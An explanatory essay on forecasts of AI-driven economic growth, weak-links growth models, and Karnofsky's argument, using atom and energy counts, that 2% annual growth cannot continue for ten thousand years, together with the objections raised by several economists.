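To calibrate their model, they estimated how much of past growth came from automation. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. They measured the pace of automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool, an approach they call "heroic". The 87% estimate falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3.

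If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income then becomes infinite by about 2060, so growth would pass 30% before then. This scenario of explosive growth within 35 years comes from two of the leading sceptics.

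Chad Jones takes a similar middle position in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), calling faster growth "distinctly possible" but expecting weak links to delay it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a more cautious lesson from the same article. Computing power has become about 100 million times cheaper since the early 1970s, but American growth did not speed up. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti expect.

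Davidson and Korinek have since modeled this question with Halperin and Houlden. In their model, the economy contains a network of fields whose innovations help one another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that growth can still head toward infinity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Figures in Davidson's 2021 report suggest that such a process might start in AI software. For the whole American economy, b, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is about 3.1. The report cites estimates equivalent to 0.2 for computer hardware and 0.15 for machine-learning software. With b at 0.15, doubling the efficiency of AI software cuts the percentage gain from a given research effort by only about 10%. If AI does the research, the same doubling also lets existing hardware run twice as many AI researchers. Progress in AI software could then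 accelerate even if the rest of the economy did not, unless experiments or a shortage of hardware held it back. Faster AI research would still have to overcome the weak links elsewhere in the economy before it affected GWP.

### AI and growth so far

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. The effect on the wider economy is harder to see. In September 2025, Harford noted that GDP growth was still lower than in the 1960s, even though computers kept getting more productive.

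Economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity growth in the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade, and a reply in which Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points a year. Even the higher figure would be hard to detect in a few years of data, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year.

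Continued slow growth would be evidence against the view that automated coding will quickly lift the whole economy, but it would be little evidence about full automation. If software is 2% of GDP and most other work still needs people, the weak-links model also predicts a small effect from automating software. In that model, growth explodes only after the last weak links are gone. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep a few, so GDP would be almost no help in predicting which will happen.

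Davidson expects explosive growth to appear in some industries before it reaches GDP, so other statistics might give earlier warning. He cites William Nordhaus, who looked for seven signs of explosive growth in American data up to 2014, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. Five pointed away from it, and the other two pointed to it only around 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share eventually reaches 100% if machines take over every task, and falls to zero if some tasks always need people. The actual share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, which is too early for today's AI systems to have been the main cause.

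## This Can't Go On: why 2% growth cannot last ten thousand years

People who reject forecasts of explosive growth often assume the economy will keep growing at about today's rate. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calls this outlook "Business As Usual" and argues that it cannot last ten thousand years. He compares the size of an economy that grows 2% a year with the number of atoms in the galaxy, so his argument doesn't depend on a theory of AI or of where ideas come from.

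### The atoms calculation

World output has been growing faster than 2%, but part of that comes from poorer countries catching up. Karnofsky uses 2% as a rough rate for economies that are already rich. Output then doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has grown by a factor of

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

For the atoms, Karnofsky takes a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass, 4.5 × 10^12 times that of the Sun. Treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element, gives the largest possible count:

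(4.5 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^30 kg) / (1.67 × 10^−27 kg) ≈ 5.4 × 10^69

Each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy. Because nothing travels faster than light, people could not reach matter beyond the galaxy within 8,200 years, or even most of the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years across.

Karnofsky adapted the calculation from Hanson's *Limits to growth* (2009), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson assumed that the economy would keep doubling every 15 years, which multiplies it by 10^200 in ten thousand years. Each atom in the galaxy would then have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. *The future of growth* (Magnus Vinding, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) adds that at Hanson's rate, reaching one person per atom would take only about three thousand years.

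The details of these estimates hardly matter, because ten times as much matter allows only 116 more years of 2% growth. Karnofsky's figure for the galaxy's mass includes dark matter, which does not consist of atoms. A lower mass estimate that counts only ordinary matter gives about 10^68 atoms, but this moves the date less than two centuries earlier. Using 10^80 atoms, a common estimate for the whole observable universe, would delay it by about 1,100 years.

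| Growth | Doubling time | Years until output is 3 × 10^70 times today's | Years until it is 10^80 times today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 70 years | 16,300 | 18,500 |
| 2% a year | 35 years | 8,200 | 9,300 |
| 3% a year | 23 years | 5,500 | 6,200 |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 620 | 700 |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 234 | 266 |
| Doubling every month | 1 month | 20 | 22 |

Settling more of space makes little difference either. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) point out in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* that the volume people can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the years 10,000 and 20,000 of an expansion at the speed of light, that volume would increase eightfold, while an economy growing 2% a year would increase 10^86-fold. After t years, the volume would be growing at a rate of 3/t a year, which is only 0.03% after ten thousand years.

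### Murphy's limit on energy

The physicist Tom Murphy made a similar calculation for energy in 2011, on the blog Do the Math. American energy use had grown by an average of 2.9% a year since 1650. Murphy assumed a lower rate of 2.3%, which multiplies energy use by ten every century, and started from a world total of 12 terawatts. After 275 years, people would need to cover all the world's land with 20%-efficient solar panels. They would need the Sun's entire output after 1,350 years, and the output of every star in the galaxy after about 2,500.

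Nuclear fusion would not avoid the problem, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A power plant on Earth with the Sun's output would make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's. Murphy concluded that economic growth must end too, and defended that inference in a later post written as a dinner conversation with an economist.

Noah Smith, an economist who trained as a physicist, responded to the later post on his blog, Noahpinion. He accepted that energy is limited but denied that this limits growth, since economists measure growth by the value of what people produce. Murphy had argued that energy could never become a negligible part of the economy, because someone could then buy all of it. Smith replied that air is finite, essential and free, yet nobody buys it all. By the end of the post, Murphy had conceded that life could keep improving on a fixed supply of energy.

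Smith is right that the energy calculation leaves out a step, because energy limits growth only if each dollar of output requires some minimum amount of it. But Smith also expects growth to stop eventually, because people will learn to change their desires until they are satisfied with what they have. The more practical objection is that no economist's model depends on growth lasting 400 years, let alone 2,500. In these models, "long-term" growth means a trend lasting longer than a decade or two, and the limits in both calculations make no difference over that period.

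### How much value an atom can support

The atoms calculation leaves out a similar step:

output = number of atoms × value produced per atom

The speed of light limits the number of atoms we can reach. But if the value produced per atom could rise 2% a year forever, the economy could grow at that rate without any new atoms. So the argument also depends on a ceiling on value per atom. Any fixed ceiling would eventually end exponential growth, but ending 2% growth within ten thousand years requires one below about 2 × 10^16 times today's world economy per atom. The limit on atoms doesn't prove that such a ceiling exists, though it seems a safe assumption.

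The economist Bryan Caplan had raised this objection on Econlib (2009) the day before Hanson's post: "Economics is about value, not matter." He thought growth could continue forever in virtual reality, where everyone could rule a simulated utopia. In a second post, *Robin's Atoms* (Econlib, 2009), he imagined a universe containing one person and one perfect virtual-reality machine, and asked why that person's standard of living should not count as infinitely higher than ours.

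Hanson answered with a gamble offered to someone at bare subsistence, whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income. This person can either have today's average living standard, twenty times higher, for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and get a living standard 10^140 times higher only if every die shows a one. Rolling the dice gives the higher expected satisfaction, so the person should roll. Hanson doubts that any virtual experience could be worth such odds. His argument is persuasive about human beings as they are now, but it depends on what people want, which physics does not determine.

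Sandberg and Manheim try to derive the limit on growth from physics. They make deliberately generous assumptions about what the galaxy could produce over the next 100,000 years. If people turned the whole galaxy into plutonium at today's price, the return on everything humanity could invest now would be 0.075% a year. If they turned it into human bodies and each person produced as much as today's whole world economy, the return would be 0.1%. Even if each person produced 10^100 dollars' worth a year, the return would be 0.3%.

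These examples show how hard it is to keep up with compound growth, but Sandberg and Manheim chose the value per person in each case. Their limit on information is firmer. The space within reach in 100,000 years could store at most about 10^134 bits, so no being there could represent an infinite value. But the largest number that would fit in this storage has about 3 × 10^133 digits, while 100,000 years of 2% growth multiplies output by a number with only 861 digits. The limit therefore guarantees that growth ends at some point, but it doesn't rule out 2% growth for far longer than ten thousand years. Sandberg and Manheim reply that storing an enormous number is not a plausible form of value. They are probably right, but this is again a judgment about what is worth having.

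### Objections from Cowen and Crawford

In Marginal Revolution's *Eternal economic growth and Effective Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen objects to the calculation. He was answering people who use the limit to argue that preventing human extinction matters more than raising growth. One of his points is that growth increasingly comes from using less material and energy. This is true, and it makes Murphy's dates much less reliable as dates for the end of growth. But it does not show that value per atom can rise forever, and Cowen says the objections don't prove that eternal growth is possible.

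Cowen's more damaging point is that GDP comparisons work well between similar societies but mean little between very different ones, such as Beverly Hills and the Stone Age. Statisticians produce long GDP series by comparing each year with the next and multiplying the results. All 8,200 yearly comparisons could be sound, and their product could still fail to measure how much better off people had become. Measured GDP might then keep growing after value had reached its ceiling.

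Karnofsky's follow-up for sceptical readers, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, avoids this problem by defining 2% growth as a 2% increase each year in whatever makes today's output valuable. The limit then applies to real improvement and might not apply to official statistics. That gap doesn't help Cowen much, because growth that existed only in the statistics would be no reason to make growth a moral priority.

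Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, makes a different case for continued growth. *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw* argues that stagnation is a greater danger than running out of resources. *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* adds that people create resources through knowledge and that there will be things to invent as long as anyone has an unmet desire. Crawford's case is a good answer to someone who expects shortages to end growth soon, but it does not remove Karnofsky's limit, because even if any number of people can share an idea, each person is still made of atoms.

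### The perfect year

The follow-up post also tries to show what breaking the limit would involve. Suppose people discovered an experience worth $10^85, about 10^71 times everything the world now produces in a year. A single person having it would make the economy larger than several of today's world economies per atom in the galaxy. But a risk-neutral person who valued life at no more than a year of world output would accept near-certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of that experience. If one such person per atom in the galaxy took that gamble, there would be about a 90% chance that they all died.

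Karnofsky then supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of world output. He imagines every atom in the galaxy becoming a person who has a "perfect year", in which every second is that good. He calculates that this would be worth 3 × 10^78 of today's world economies, which 2% growth would reach in 9,150 years. He uses 3 × 10^8 as the number of seconds in a year instead of about 3 × 10^7, but correcting this makes the date only about 116 years earlier. After another 1,200 years of growth, each atom would have to support a year about 20 billion times better than the perfect year.

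The perfect year is not a true upper limit. Karnofsky reasons that no second can be worth more than a year of world output, because that output includes the value of every second in the year. But GDP leaves out many of life's best moments, which nobody sells, and a redesigned mind might enjoy far better ones. Karnofsky accepts that 2% growth for that long is "possible in theory" and that his argument is not a mathematical proof.

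The post's better argument is that growth is unlikely to hold steady at 2% for ten thousand years, even if the ceiling is very high. Reaching the values this growth implies would probably require people to understand what makes an experience valuable and how to arrange matter to produce it. A civilization that knew this would probably rearrange its matter quickly, especially if digital people could do centuries of work in a year. Without that knowledge, growth would presumably slow long before then. The argument makes such long-lasting growth improbable rather than impossible, which is enough for Karnofsky's broader case.

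### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

*This Can't Go On* lists three alternatives to steady growth. In stagnation, growth gradually fades. In an explosion, growth first becomes much faster. In a collapse, a catastrophe destroys so much that the economy never regains today's level of growth, or humanity dies out. Karnofsky allows that something else might happen, such as repeated booms and crashes.

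Explosive growth would also have to give way to slow growth, but sooner. Karnofsky calculates that output could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20 years, before reaching the same limit. Energy might become scarce much earlier. If energy use rose in step with output, 30% annual growth would bring it to the limit of Murphy's supply from solar panels on land in about 24 years. By then the economy would be almost 600 times as large, which fits Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion that fundamental physical limits are too distant to block explosive growth this century.

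The limit on total growth also supports Karnofsky's claim that this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. A century of 2% growth multiplies output about sevenfold, so 82 such centuries would reach the limit of 3 × 10^70 times today's output. More centuries could grow this fast only if output shrank in others. The estimate of 80 is rough, since a ceiling 10^100 times higher would allow nearly 200. But if civilization lasts a million years, or ten thousand centuries, either number is a small fraction of those centuries.

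The limit gives no reason to expect one of the three outcomes over the others. Because growth has accelerated over the long run, Karnofsky thinks stagnation is not the most likely outcome, but his argument relies on Roodman's disputed extrapolation. The case for collapse comes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which discusses dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Cowen expects the world to end long before growth reaches any physical limit.

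Recent trends most strongly support stagnation. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding points out that world growth fell from about 6% in the mid-1960s to about 3.5% after the economy had doubled three times. Previously, three doublings had brought faster growth. Vinding also notes that economists' long-range projections mostly show growth continuing to decline.

Chad Jones's theory of growth gives a reason why 2% growth cannot last that doesn't depend on the number of atoms. The theory forecasts long-run growth in living standards of just 0.3% a year, and even that requires a growing population. If the number of researchers stayed fixed, ideas got harder to find at the usual estimated rate (b = 3.1) and productivity growth started at 2%, growth would fall below 0.3% within a century. After 8,200 years, productivity would be only about 7.5 times today's level, and the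 economy would have stagnated with nearly all of the galaxy's atoms unused.

In *One Cold Link*, Karnofsky picks out two reasons from Jones's paper why growth might rise instead. First, fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people do research, so there is room for many more researchers, especially in China and India. Women were still less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, and by one estimate, removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over the next century. These gains would also run out eventually. Second, if machines take over enough of the work of finding ideas, Jones's model can produce a singularity. Whether the economy stagnates or explodes therefore depends on the number of researchers and on automation, neither of which can be inferred from the atom count.

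The limit also gives no reason to expect growth to end this century in particular. Sandberg and Manheim say that their argument does not imply that the turning point is imminent. If output grew 2% a year until 2100, it would be about 4.3 times as large as it is now. That is less than one of the seventy factors of ten in Karnofsky's calculation, and it would leave room for another 8,000 years of growth at the same rate.
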